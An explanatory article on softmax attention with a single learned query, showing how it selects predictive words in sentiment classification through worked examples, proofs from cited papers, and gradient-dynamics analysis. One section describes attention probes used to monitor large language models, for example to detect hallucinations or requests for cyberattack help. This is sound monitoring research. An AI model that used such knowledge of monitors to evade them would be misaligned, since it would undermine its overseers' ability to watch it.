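# Softmax attention as token selection: how a learned query vector picks out the predictive words in sentiment classification

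## What does an attention readout with a learned query compute?

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text, usually a film or restaurant review, expresses a positive or a negative opinion. A neural network for this task has to turn a review of any length into a single number. It can do this with softmax attention, which gives every word a weight, and then classify the weighted average of the word vectors. In the simplest version, the weights come from comparing each word with a single query vector, which is learned in training and then stays the same for every review. Researchers study this model because they can prove results about which words get the most weight. The model also matters because people often read the weights as an explanation of the classifier's decision, and it is not obvious that they should.

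### The model

The classifier first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each word w in the vocabulary has an embedding E_w, a vector of d numbers that training adjusts. The query vector p and the output vector v also have d numbers each. Writing E_i for the embedding of the i-th token in a text of T tokens, the model of Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, works in four steps:

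1. The attention logit of each token is its dot product with the query: a_i = p·E_i.
2. The attention weight of each token is q_i = exp(a_i) / Σ_j exp(a_j), where the sum runs over all tokens in the text.
3. The sentiment value of each token is its dot product with the output vector: c_i = E_i·v.
4. The output is the weighted average f = Σ_i q_i c_i.

The sign of f gives the predicted label, +1 for positive and −1 for negative. The predicted probability that the review is positive is 1/(1 + exp(−f)). Averaging the embeddings and then taking the dot product with v gives the same f.

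The second step applies the softmax, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1 within each text. The weights depend only on differences between logits, since the ratio of two weights is q_i/q_j = exp(a_i − a_j). Adding the same constant to every logit therefore does not change the weights. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the weight.

The dot product of a word's embedding with p is the word's logit, which determines how much weight the word gets, and the dot product with v is its sentiment value. A word with a large logit and a sentiment value near zero takes weight from the others and pulls f toward zero, while a strongly negative word with a low logit has little effect on f. In two dimensions, with p = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), a word's first coordinate is its logit and its second is its sentiment value. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) used a three-dimensional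 version of this arrangement for synthetic experiments in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, because it let them give a token any sentiment value regardless of its logit. In a trained model, p and v need not be orthogonal, so a change to E_w that raises one dot product will often shift the other.

### One text worked through

If the tokens in "the film superb" have logits 0, 0 and 2 and sentiment values 0, 0.1 and 3, the exponentials of the logits are 1, 1 and 7.39. These sum to 9.39, so the weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. The output is 0.11 × 0 + 0.11 × 0.1 + 0.79 × 3, or about 2.37 using the unrounded weights, and the probability of a positive label is about 0.91.

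Tripling the length of the query p without changing its direction triples every logit, so the logit of "superb" rises from 2 to 6 while the other two stay at 0.

| Query | Weight on "superb" | Output f | Probability of positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (plain average) | 0.333 | 1.03 | 0.74 |
| p | 0.787 | 2.37 | 0.91 |
| 3p | 0.995 | 2.99 | 0.95 |

With a zero query, all logits are equal and the model takes a plain average. As the query grows, the ratio between the weight on "superb" and the weight on "film" goes from 1 to 7.4 to 403, and in the limit all the weight is on "superb". Attention can *select* a token in this sense, even though the softmax never gives any token a weight of exactly zero. The selected set of a text is the set of tokens with the largest logit. If two different tokens tie for the largest logit, scaling the query does not separate them, and they split the weight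 equally in the limit.

Selecting one token is harder in a long text than among three tokens. The IMDB film reviews that Wu and colleagues used average 239 words. If one word in a review of that length has a logit of 2 and the other 238 have a logit of 0, that word gets only 3% of the weight. Tripling the query vector triples the logits and raises the word's weight to 63%. To reach 95%, its logit has to exceed the others by about 8.4. Longer texts therefore require a query vector with a larger norm, and a query that nearly selects one word in a short snippet may do little more than average the words in a full review.

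### What training adjusts

The logistic loss measures the error on a text with true label y. It equals log(1 + exp(−y f)), which is small when f has the right sign and a large magnitude. The training loss is the average over all n texts. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the trainable parameters a small step in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. Gradient flow is the idealized version with infinitely small steps, so the parameters move along a smooth curve. Theorists often prefer it because the algebra is simpler.

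In the example, with a true label of +1, the loss is about 0.30 for the zero query, 0.09 for p and 0.05 for 3p. Lengthening this query lowers the loss. If the label were −1, say because the reviewer was being sarcastic, the loss at p would be about 2.46 and lengthening the query would raise it. What matters for training is therefore the sentiment value multiplied by the true label, γ_i = y c_i, which Tarzanagh and colleagues call the token's score. A high token score means that the token supports the correct answer. (The attention logit, which is also a kind of score, does not involve the label at all.)

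Studies differ in which parts they train. Wu and colleagues fix v as a vector of length 1 and train the embeddings and p. They draw the starting values at random with variance 1/d, which gives p and every embedding a length of about 1 but makes their dot products small, typically around 1/√d. With d = 10,000, the logits start with magnitudes around 0.01. The model therefore starts very close to the plain average in the first row of the table, and any selection it shows later comes from training. Where the query ends up if training continues is harder to determine and depends on the data.

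### Where the learned query came from

Attention entered this literature through machine translation, where the query changed as the system produced each word. Earlier neural translation systems compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector before translating it. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this vector was a bottleneck for long sentences. Their system kept one vector per source word and took a softmax-weighted average of them before producing each target word. A small neural network computed the logits from each source vector and the decoder's current state, so the weights changed with each target word. For systems trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this method raised the English-to-French BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

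A classifier produces one label rather than a sequence of words, so it has no changing decoder state to use as a query. *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) instead uses a "context vector", which starts with random values and is trained with the rest of the network. The paper describes this vector as a fixed query for the informative word. The model uses one such vector to combine words into sentence vectors and another to combine sentence vectors into a document vector. The paper also points out that all-zero context vectors would give uniform weights, which makes plain averaging a natural baseline. On Yelp reviews from 2013, with five possible ratings, accuracy was 68.2% with attention and 67.0% with averaging; on IMDB, with ten ratings, it was 49.4% and 47.8%. Attention beat averaging on all six datasets, but the gains were modest.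 Most of the improvement over earlier neural networks came from the hierarchical structure, since the averaging version already beat a word-based convolutional network by 7.3 points on the same Yelp data.

The third ancestor is the classification token. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) placed a special token, [CLS], in front of every input to their language model and passed its final vector to the output layer for tasks such as sentiment analysis. BERT is a transformer, a network built from layers of self-attention in which every token has its own query and takes a weighted average over the whole text. Theoretical papers commonly describe p as the embedding of [CLS], which is accurate for a single layer. But BERT has 12 or 24 layers, and after the first one the [CLS] vector contains information from the text, so its query in later layers varies from review to review. The one-layer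 model covers only the first layer.

### Why the key-query matrix can go

Self-attention normally also uses a key-query matrix W, so the logit between two tokens x_i and x_j is x_iᵀWx_j. Tarzanagh and colleagues derive the single-query readout by appending a trainable vector u to the text and keeping only its row of logits, uᵀWx_j. Each of these logits is the dot product of x_j with the vector Wᵀu. For any u and W, the single query p = Wᵀu therefore gives exactly the same attention weights, so the matrix adds nothing to what the readout can compute.

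Training might still behave differently, because W has d² adjustable numbers and p has only d. The first lemma in Tarzanagh and colleagues' paper rules this out for plain gradient descent with u held fixed. The loss depends on W only through p = Wᵀu. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to p, the chain rule gives ugᵀ as the gradient with respect to W. A step of size η/‖u‖² on the matrix then changes it to

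W − (η/‖u‖²) ugᵀ.

Multiplying the transpose of this by u gives Wᵀu − (η/‖u‖²) g(uᵀu) = p − ηg, which is a gradient step of size η on the query p.

The lemma also specifies a starting point, W(0) = u p(0)ᵀ/‖u‖². W(t) = u p(t)ᵀ/‖u‖² then holds at every step t, so the query determines the entire matrix. If W starts somewhere else with the same Wᵀu, the query still follows the same path, and the matrix only has an extra component that does not affect the weights. This is why Wu and colleagues drop W and work with p alone.

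The two versions can represent the same functions but still learn different queries. This can happen when training updates u and W together or when an optimizer such as AdamW rescales each parameter's step separately, because both change how fast Wᵀu moves in different directions.

### Readouts on language-model activations

Researchers now also use this formula in probes that monitor large language models. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations while the model itself stays unchanged. In these probes, the language model's hidden states, one vector per token, replace the embeddings. Unlike the basic model's embeddings, these vectors depend on context, so "good" can have different vectors in "not good" and "very good".

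CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained such a probe, with a learned query vector, to detect statements in a model's output that its source material does not support. EleutherAI's 2025 write-up *Attention Probes* describes the design as "cross-attention with one learned query token". It names a 2025 paper by Kantamneni and colleagues as the earliest example EleutherAI knew of, although CH-Wang and colleagues' version is older. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, apply the readout to a question before the model answers it, to estimate how likely the model is to answer wrongly. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses attention probes to predict a reasoning model's final answer while the model is still writing its reasoning. Kramár,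 Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested versions with several queries for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind deployed in Gemini.

Many of these probes deliberately start as plain averages. EleutherAI initializes the query to zero, and *ReLope* (2026), which predicts whether a model that handles images and text will answer correctly, initializes it near zero. The gain from moving away from the average varies a lot. Miftakhova and Zaytsev report advantages of up to 23.1 points of ROC-AUC (a measure of ranking quality on which chance is 50 and perfection 100) over a linear probe on averaged states. EleutherAI's single-query probes had mixed results against the plain average. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025)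 found attention best overall but only slightly ahead of the average, and they suggest this is because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its tokens. A learned query should help most when a few tokens carry the evidence, and sentiment probably falls between these two cases.

Some designs change how strongly the readout can favor single tokens. Kramár and colleagues found that softmax weighting raised too many false alarms on long inputs. One of their alternatives drops the query when the probe is in use and outputs the largest token value directly, so that a short harmful passage does not get lost in a long text. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) instead limits selection, in a probe tested on IMDB reviews and other data. The probe passes each logit through tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1. No token can then get more than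 e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another, however large the query vector grows. In a text of 239 tokens, the top token gets at most about 3% of the weight. The probe applies this weighting within each layer of the language model and then across layers. On a benchmark of toxic prompts, it still raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 73.5 with simple pooling to 80.5, so a learned query can be useful even when it cannot select single words.

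## What can this readout classify that a word count cannot?

A weighted word count gives every word in the vocabulary a number, adds up the numbers of the words in a text, and predicts positive if the total is above zero. If each word has one fixed embedding, some weighted word count gives the same labels as the attention readout. Attention has an advantage when a token's vector depends on its context, or when the tokens are noisy and only a few of them indicate the sentiment.

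### The predicted label is that of a word count

In the model of Wu and colleagues, the output is f = Σ_i exp(a_i) c_i / Σ_j exp(a_j). The denominator is always positive, so f has the same sign as Σ_i exp(a_i) c_i. Both a_i and c_i depend only on which word stands at position i. A word w that occurs n_w times therefore adds n_w exp(a_w) c_w to this sum, and the predicted label is that of a word count with weights

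β_w = exp(a_w) c_w.

For "the film superb" in the previous section, the word weights are 0, 0.1 and 22.2. They add up to 22.3, and dividing that sum by 9.39 gives the output of 2.37.

The converse also holds. Given any word weights β_w, we can set the query to zero and each embedding to β_w v, where v has length 1. The output is then the plain average of the word weights, which has the same sign as their total. So a trained query adds nothing to the set of labelings that plain averaging can represent. (Since only the product exp(a_w) c_w matters for the label, a model can also trade attention against sentiment value without changing any prediction.)

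The size of f does differ, because f is an average and never exceeds the largest sentiment value in the text, however many positive words there are. A text of ten copies of "superb" has a total of 222 but an output of 3, the same output as a single "superb". The probability of a positive label stays at 0.95, and the loss on this text cannot fall below 0.049 unless training raises the sentiment value of "superb". In logistic regression on word counts, each additional positive word raises the predicted probability of a positive label.

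Neutral words can shrink the output without changing the label. If we add 100 words with a logit and sentiment value of 0 to "the film superb", the total remains 22.3, but the denominator grows to 109.4. The label stays positive, while f drops from 2.37 to 0.20 and the loss rises from 0.09 to 0.60. Tripling the query brings f back up to 2.39. In the basic model, attention mainly keeps filler words from diluting the output. Training minimizes the loss rather than the number of wrong labels, so the readout and a word count can end up with different word weights even though each could represent the other's labels.

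### Negation

Suppose "good" and "not bad" are positive texts and "bad" and "not good" are negative ones. No word weights can classify all four correctly:

- "Good" is positive and "not good" is negative, so adding "not" must lower the total. This requires β_not < 0.
- "Bad" is negative and "not bad" is positive, so adding "not" must raise the total. This requires β_not > 0.

They cannot both be true. The argument compares totals with each other, so it also rules out word counts with a nonzero threshold. By the equivalence above, it applies to the attention readout whatever the embedding dimension, query or amount of training data. The readout can classify at most three of the four texts correctly.

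The proof relies on a single denominator. If we add the outputs of two readouts with separate queries, the sum is no longer a word count. Suppose the first readout has sentiment values of 2 for "good", −2 for "bad" and 0 for "not", with a query that selects "not" whenever it occurs. The second has values of −1, 1 and 0, with a query that ignores "not" if there is another word. Then "good" gets 2 − 1 = 1, "not good" gets 0 − 1 = −1, "bad" gets −1 and "not bad" gets 1, so all four labels are right. But this model reverses the sentiment whenever "not" occurs, and it still ignores word order. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, so any number of such readouts must give them the same output.

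An earlier layer that mixes neighbouring words removes both limits. Suppose this layer computes each token's vector from the word and the one before it, so that "good" has a different vector after "not" than on its own. The readout then counts word pairs. It can give "good" a sentiment value of 2, "good" after "not" −2, "bad" after "not" 1, and "not" itself 0. Even a plain average then gives −1 for "not good" and 0.5 for "not bad". For a plain average to work, the layer must do more than add a transformed copy of the previous word's vector. Otherwise, "not" contributes the same amount to both texts and the contradiction returns.

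Self-attention layers can do this kind of mixing when the vectors also encode positions, and so can recurrent layers, which read a text word by word. Most trained sentiment models have such layers. For example, Yang and colleagues' network has recurrent layers below its attention readouts, and Wu and colleagues used a two-layer model for their experiments on reviews. The word-count equivalence therefore does not hold for the original words in these models.

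Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024) illustrate the role of context with a synthetic sentiment task in *Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression*. Each text has two sentences, such as a question and an answer, and the label depends only on the sentiment of the second. They trained a logistic regression on the [CLS] vector at each layer of pretrained transformers. Accuracy was 50% before the first layer and high in the hidden layers, including on texts with changed words and sentence structure. The initial [CLS] vector is the same for every text, so the 50% doesn't measure what a word count could achieve. The experiment does show that the later layers collect enough information about the second sentence in one vector for a linear classifier to predict the label.

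### One informative token at an unknown position

The equivalence with a word count also requires that the model can choose every word's embedding. A probe on a language model's hidden states cannot choose its input vectors, and because they vary with context, there is no fixed list of words to weight. A token x adds exp(p·x)(v·x) to the total under attention but only v·x under plain averaging. No choice of v lets plain averaging reproduce the attention term, so selection can change what the classifier is able to do.

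Marion and colleagues' main task, single-location regression, isolates this case. The input is a sequence of T random vectors x_1, …, x_T with d numbers each, and the target is a number instead of a label. One token, at a random position J, determines it:

Y = x_J·v* + noise.

The relevant token has mean √(d/2) k* and variance σ² in each coordinate, while all other tokens have mean zero and variance 1. The vectors k* and v* are unknown, orthogonal and of length 1. A predictor uses its query to find the relevant token, which requires learning k*, and its output vector to read that token's value, which requires learning v*. With σ² = 1/2, all tokens have the same expected squared length, so the relevant one does not stand out by its length.

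In the question-and-answer example, k* would stand for "a sentiment word in the second sentence" and v* for positive versus negative. Sentiment words in the question also have a nonzero dot product with v*, but they should not affect the classification.

A linear predictor has a fixed coefficient for every coordinate at every position, and these cannot change when the relevant token moves. If all positions are equally likely, the best linear predictor is b Σ_i x_i·v* for some number b. Its expected squared error has a part (1 − b)²σ² from the relevant token, a part b²(T − 1) from the others, and the variance ε² of the noise in the target. Minimizing over b gives b = σ²/(σ² + T − 1) and an error of

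ε² + σ² − σ⁴/(σ² + T − 1).

A predictor that always outputs zero has an error of ε² + σ². With σ² = 1/2 and no noise in the target, that error is 0.5, while the linear predictor's error for ten tokens is 0.474. The difference vanishes as T grows.

Marion and colleagues prove that, with k* and v* as its parameters, their attention predictor's error approaches ε², the lowest possible value, as d grows, provided T grows more slowly than d. They also prove that gradient descent can find k* and v*, up to a joint change of sign that leaves the predictions the same.

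The predictor replaces the softmax with erf, an S-shaped function that acts on each logit separately, so that the expectations can be computed. The convergence proof uses the exact expected error rather than the error on a finite dataset. It also assumes that training starts with the query orthogonal to v*, the output vector orthogonal to k*, and the query and output vector orthogonal to each other. Guaranteeing such a start requires knowing k* and v*, although random vectors in high dimensions come close. In simulations with d = 400 and ten tokens, gradient descent recovered both directions from random starts, but it did so reliably only if the factor multiplying the logits shrank during training.

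### Why softmax fits this task

Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, analyze the softmax itself. In one version of their task, the relevant token's projection on k* has a mean that is s standard deviations above that of the other tokens. Let χ_i be the projection of token i, measured in standard deviations. The observed χ_i is exp(sχ_i − s²/2) times as likely if token i is relevant as it is otherwise. Since all positions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

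P(token i is relevant) = exp(sχ_i) / Σ_j exp(sχ_j).

These probabilities are a softmax with a query in the direction k*. The best prediction of the target is the average of the values x_i·v* weighted by these probabilities, which is what the readout computes. So with the right parameters, softmax attention reaches the Bayes risk, the lowest error any predictor can have, at every sequence length and signal strength. The best query here has a finite norm, proportional to s. If s is small, a query with a larger norm would put too much weight on a token that may well be the wrong one.

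The obvious competitor is linear attention, which theorists often study because it is easier to analyze. It replaces the weight exp(a_i) by 1 + a_i and drops the denominator. Duranthon and colleagues derive its lowest error for a target with variance 1 (for a subset of parameters to which, they argue, training leads):

1 − (T + s²(T − 1)) / (T² + s²(T − 1)).

For large s, the error of linear attention shrinks only in proportion to 1/s², while the softmax error shrinks exponentially in s². With ten tokens and s = 5, linear attention has an error of 0.28, and softmax has an error below 0.01. In a second version of the task, the relevant token is the one with the largest projection on k*. The softmax error goes to zero at any sequence length as the query grows. Linear attention has an error of 0.66 for ten tokens and 0.93 for a hundred, compared with 1 for predicting zero.

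Part of the difference comes from the softmax denominator. Suppose there is no signal and texts have one, two or three tokens with equal probability. Softmax attention can then average each text correctly, with an error of 0.39. Linear attention has to use one scale factor for all lengths, so its error is 0.50. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports a related effect in a task where the model has to infer a linear rule from examples in its input and apply it to a new case. Softmax models trained on lists of 40 examples also worked on longer lists, while linear attention models did not.

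These results mostly concern the best possible parameters. For finite datasets, Duranthon and colleagues used the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and checked it against numerical optimization. Softmax attention no longer reached the lowest possible error, but it beat linear attention in every setting they tested with three tokens.

On the task of applying a linear rule, however, *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) found that linear attention consistently did better than softmax, though the gap narrowed for longer inputs. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (Gabet, Boursier and Boyer, 2026) helps to explain this pattern with a proof about attention whose query varies with the input. When the best classifier is linear, a single softmax head (one attention unit with its own query) can represent it exactly. Removing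 noise from points that belong to several clusters first requires identifying which cluster each point came from. Two softmax heads can remove the noise optimally, and no number of linear heads comes close to that performance.

The exact match between softmax and Bayes' rule also requires a single direction k*. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) let the relevant token's direction vary between texts as a combination of several hidden directions, and average the outputs of several heads. Standard softmax is then generally suboptimal, because a head that does not match the current text still adds noise. They achieve the lowest possible error by normalizing all the heads together.

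### How strong the signal has to be

Sentiment classification predicts a label instead of a number. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025) study a closer task in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*. In positive texts, R of the T tokens contain a hidden direction with strength s, again measured in standard deviations of the noise. Negative texts contain only noise. A positive text is like a review whose only sign of approval is one short phrase.

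Averaging the tokens leaves a signal of sR/T along the hidden direction and noise with a standard deviation of 1/√T, so the signal-to-noise ratio is sR/√T. For a fixed R, the error of a classifier on the plain average therefore vanishes only if s grows faster than √T, and the same is true of a linear classifier on the whole sequence. Attention works with a much smaller s, because the largest of T noise values is about √(2 log T) and an informative token stands out once s is above this level. Barnfield and colleagues prove that the lowest error of the attention classifier goes to zero if s stays above √(2 log T) by a constant factor as T grows.

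| Tokens T | Strength at which the plain average still has 31% errors (√T) | Threshold for attention in long texts (√(2 log T)) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 239 | 15.5 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.3 |

The table assumes one informative token and equal numbers of positive and negative texts. At the average IMDB length of 239 tokens, a strength of 5 is above the attention threshold, but the plain average would misclassify 44% of the texts.

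The ratio sR/√T can also be used to tell when attention is hardly needed. If 16 of the 239 tokens carry the signal, the ratio is about s, and a plain average works well at moderate signal strengths. This is consistent with attention's small advantage in McKenzie and colleagues' probes for high-stakes conversations.

Barnfield and colleagues also show that the softmax matters here. If a function that rises from 0 to 1 weights each token separately, the classifier again needs a strength above √T, because about half of the noise tokens have a positive dot product with any query and each of them keeps a substantial weight. This is consistent with the success of erf in Marion and colleagues' task, where the signal has strength √(d/2). T grows more slowly than d there, so the signal is far above √T.

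A query is useful only if it points in roughly the right direction. Barnfield and colleagues trained the query with two gradient steps and then fitted the output vector fully. With enough data, the query aligned with the hidden direction, but for some settings it pointed the opposite way and gave more weight to the noise. With a poorly aligned query, attention can make more errors than a linear classifier, even if the output vector is fitted on unlimited data. *Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models* (2026), which builds on this work, also proves that training finds the direction only up to its sign.

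### Comparison with fully connected networks

A linear classifier is a weak baseline. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares attention with a stronger one, a fully connected network. This network joins all the token vectors into one long input and passes it through layers in which every unit connects to every number. The task, adapted from *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (2023), gives the model T random tokens and a list of m positions, and the correct output is the average of the tokens at those positions.

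A one-layer transformer with a width of order d + m log T provably learns the task by gradient descent on the expected error. A fully connected network whose first layer has fewer than Td units cannot represent the task exactly, whatever its depth, because a first layer that narrow maps some direction of the input to zero, and the correct output depends on every direction.

The dependence on length is logarithmic for the transformer and linear for the fully connected network. But the theorem's lower bound on the error is small. In Wang and colleagues' experimental setting, with T = 200, d = 5 and m = 3, a fully connected network with fewer than 1,000 units in its first layer has an expected squared error of at least 0.0016, compared with 1.67 for always predicting zero. A narrower network therefore cannot solve the task exactly, but it might still approximate the solution well. The task is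 also easier for attention than finding a sentiment word, because the input specifies which positions matter. The transformer has to learn to match position codes, and its query changes with every input.

*When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) compares how many training examples each architecture needs for a more general task, in which the output can be any reasonably simple function of the m relevant tokens. A fully connected network of any size needs at least on the order of Td examples, even if all output positions depend on the same tokens. A transformer with at least m attention heads needs a number that hardly depends on T. With fewer heads, it cannot learn the task from any amount of data. One head was enough for Wang and colleagues because their target was an average. If the output depends on how several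 tokens combine, a single weighted average loses information that later layers cannot restore.

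## How does training teach the model which words predict the label?

Gradient descent first raises the sentiment values of words that occur more often in positive reviews and lowers those of words that occur more often in negative reviews. The query changes later, because its gradient is close to zero until the sentiment values differ. Four short reviews are enough to work through both stages by hand. The positive ones are "superb film plot" and "superb cast film", and the negative ones are "dull film plot" and "dull cast film".

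### Signed frequency

Wu and colleagues measure how well a word w predicts the label by its signed frequency α_w. This is the word's count in positive texts minus its count in negative texts, divided by the number of tokens in the dataset, which is 12 for the four reviews.

| Word | Count in positive reviews | Count in negative reviews | Signed frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| superb | 2 | 0 | 1/6 |
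| dull | 0 | 2 | −1/6 |
| film | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| plot | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| cast | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Superb" and "dull" are completely predictive because each occurs under only one label. The other three words are irrelevant, including "film", the most frequent word in the corpus.

Real reviews rarely separate positive and negative words this neatly. Wu and colleagues give the example of an IMDB review that calls a film boring and painful but also contains the words "terrific" and "funny". Such occurrences lower a positive word's signed frequency. Signed frequency also depends on how common a word is, so a word that makes up one in a thousand tokens and has 80% of its occurrences in positive reviews has a signed frequency of only 0.0006.

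### The first gradient step

The model starts with small random dot products, so the attention weights are close to 1/T and the output f is close to zero. The model gives the wrong label probability g = 1/(1 + exp(y f)), which is about 1/2 for every text at the start. The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to f is −y g, so gradient descent pushes f toward the true label with strength g.

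A change in the embedding E_w affects f through both the sentiment value and the logit. For each occurrence of w at a position i, the gradient of f is

q_i v + q_i (c_i − f) p.

The term with v comes from the sentiment value, and the term with p comes from the logit. Since c_i and f both start near zero, the p term is negligible. What remains is v/T per occurrence. Multiplying by y/2 and averaging over all texts gives α_w v/2. One gradient step of size η therefore changes the embedding to

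E_w + (η/2) α_w v + a small error.

This is Lemma 4.1 of Wu and colleagues. The output vector v has length 1, so the step adds ηα_w/2 to the word's sentiment value. With η = 24, "superb" reaches a sentiment value of about 2, "dull" reaches about −2, and the other words stay near 0. The query hardly moves because its gradient depends on differences between sentiment values, which were still close to zero when the step began.

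Up to the small error, this first step is the same as in logistic regression on word counts divided by text length. If all of that model's word weights start at zero, one gradient step also gives each word a weight proportional to its signed frequency, so attention has not yet contributed anything. With ordinary step sizes, training needs many steps to reach sentiment values of this size, but those steps add up to about the same change as long as the outputs and logits stay near zero.

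Models with other architectures also seem to learn in this order. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) found that recurrent translation models first learn to translate individual words from co-occurrence statistics, and that this knowledge then drives how they learn attention. *Context Staircase* (2026) reports that in arithmetic tasks with near-uniform attention, the labels that occur with a token determine how training changes its embedding.

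### Why the lemma needs many dimensions

The derivation assumed that all the initial dot products are negligible. They are around 1/√d in magnitude, so this holds only when d is large. With 16 dimensions, typical logits and initial sentiment values would both be around 0.25 in magnitude. The largest dot product between any pair of vectors also tends to grow with vocabulary size, but only logarithmically.

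The lemma holds with probability at least 1 − δ if d is at least 256 and at least (2 log(|S|²/δ))², where |S| is the size of the vocabulary. For a failure probability of 1%, the four-review corpus needs 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 30,000 words needs about 2,500. Under this condition, the errors in the query and in every embedding have a length of at most

11 η d^(−1/4).

The bound is loose. It should be small compared with the change in the embedding of "superb", which has length η/12, but with d = 256 dimensions it is 2.75η. It falls below η/12 only when d exceeds about 300 million. Much of the looseness arises because the proof simplifies by replacing dot products of order 1/√d with the larger number d^(−1/4). With 256 dimensions, a typical dot product is 0.06, so the actual error for "superb" should be only several percent of the change.

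The theory uses a large first step so that the change is larger than the word's random initial sentiment value. A larger step does not reduce the relative error, because the error bound and the change are both proportional to η.

### How the query learns

Wu and colleagues now hold the embeddings fixed and train only the query. Its direction of descent is the average over all texts of

g Σ_i q_i (γ_i − γ̄) E_i.

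Here γ_i = y c_i is the token score, and γ̄ = Σ_j q_j γ_j is its attention-weighted average over the text. The coefficients q_i (γ_i − γ̄) sum to zero, so we could subtract the average embedding from every E_i without changing the sum. The sum is therefore the covariance between token score and embedding within the text, with the attention weights as probabilities.

Training on a text moves the query toward the embeddings of tokens whose scores are above the text's average and away from the others, which raises the logits of the above-average tokens. If the model is already confident and correct on a text, g is small and the query barely moves. In the IMDB example, "terrific" has a negative token score because the label is negative, so this review lowers the word's logit even if most other reviews raise it.

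After the step of size 24, "superb" has a token score of 2 in the positive reviews. "Dull" also has a score of 2 in the negative reviews, since both its sentiment value and the label are negative. With equal weights, the average score in each review is 2/3, and the probability of the wrong label is 0.34. Averaging the pulls of the four reviews gives the query a velocity of about

0.075 (E_superb + E_dull − E_film) − 0.038 (E_plot + E_cast).

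The logits of "superb" and "dull" rise at the same rate. The logits of "film", "plot" and "cast" fall because weight on these words dilutes the output. The logit of "film" falls twice as fast as the other two because "film" occurs in all four reviews, while "plot" and "cast" occur in two each.

### Why learning slows down

If "superb" has weight q in a positive review and the other words have score 0, the coefficient of "superb" in the pull is 2gq(1 − q). The factor q(1 − q) is small when q is close to 0 or 1.

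| Weight on "superb" | Probability of the wrong label | Coefficient of "superb" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.151 |
| 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.058 |
| 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.012 |
| 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

As the weight on "superb" rises from 0.33 to 0.99, the coefficient falls by a factor of 63. Most of this drop occurs because "superb" now dominates the average, so its score is barely above that average. The model's growing confidence contributes less, because the output cannot exceed the sentiment value of 2 and the probability of the wrong label therefore never falls below 0.12. The query keeps growing, but more and more slowly, and its eventual direction depends on which tokens it selects.

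The first row shows that the query also learns slowly when an irrelevant word has nearly all the weight, even though the model's prediction is completely uncertain. Starting training near the plain average avoids this problem.

The same rule applies beyond sentiment classification and with more than one query. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive it for an attention head with a separate query at each position. A token's logit rises if giving that token more weight would reduce the loss by more than the weighted average across tokens, at a rate proportional to the weight it already has. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that this has the same form as REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely when their results are better than average. The matrix in the rule, diag(q)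 − qqᵀ, is the derivative of the softmax. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) also finds it central to how logits evolve when the vectors being averaged are trained at the same time.

### Why the query cannot point along the output vector

The first step moved the embedding of "superb" along v and that of "dull" along −v. The query should not also turn toward v, because it has to give both words a high logit. Adding v to the query adds each word's sentiment value to its logit, which raises the logit of "superb" by 2 and lowers that of "dull" by 2.

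If the query equals v, "superb" gets 79% of the weight in the positive reviews, but "dull" gets only 6% in the negative ones. The model still predicts the right label for all four reviews. The average loss is 0.41, about the same as with a plain average, because the loss falls on positive reviews and rises by about as much on negative ones. A query that gives both "superb" and "dull" a logit of 2 has a loss of 0.19.

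The covariance formula shows why this mistake does not occur in training here. If we ignore the small random dot products, each text pulls the query along v with strength y g Var(c), where Var(c) is the weighted variance of the sentiment values in the text. Positive reviews therefore pull the query toward v, and negative reviews pull it away from v. In the four-review corpus, these pulls cancel exactly.

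The random parts of the embeddings remain. The initial vectors of the two predictive words, "superb" and "dull", are nearly orthogonal to each other, to v, and to the vectors of the other words. The sum of these two vectors therefore has a dot product of about 1 with each predictive word and about 0 with the other words. Wu and colleagues expect a query that selects only predictive words to be close to a multiple of this sum, with almost no component along v.

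High-dimensional embeddings also help the query. With one-dimensional embeddings, "superb" and "dull" would lie on opposite sides of the filler words, and no query could rank both above the filler. When the embeddings are random vectors with more dimensions than there are words, the query can set each word's logit separately.

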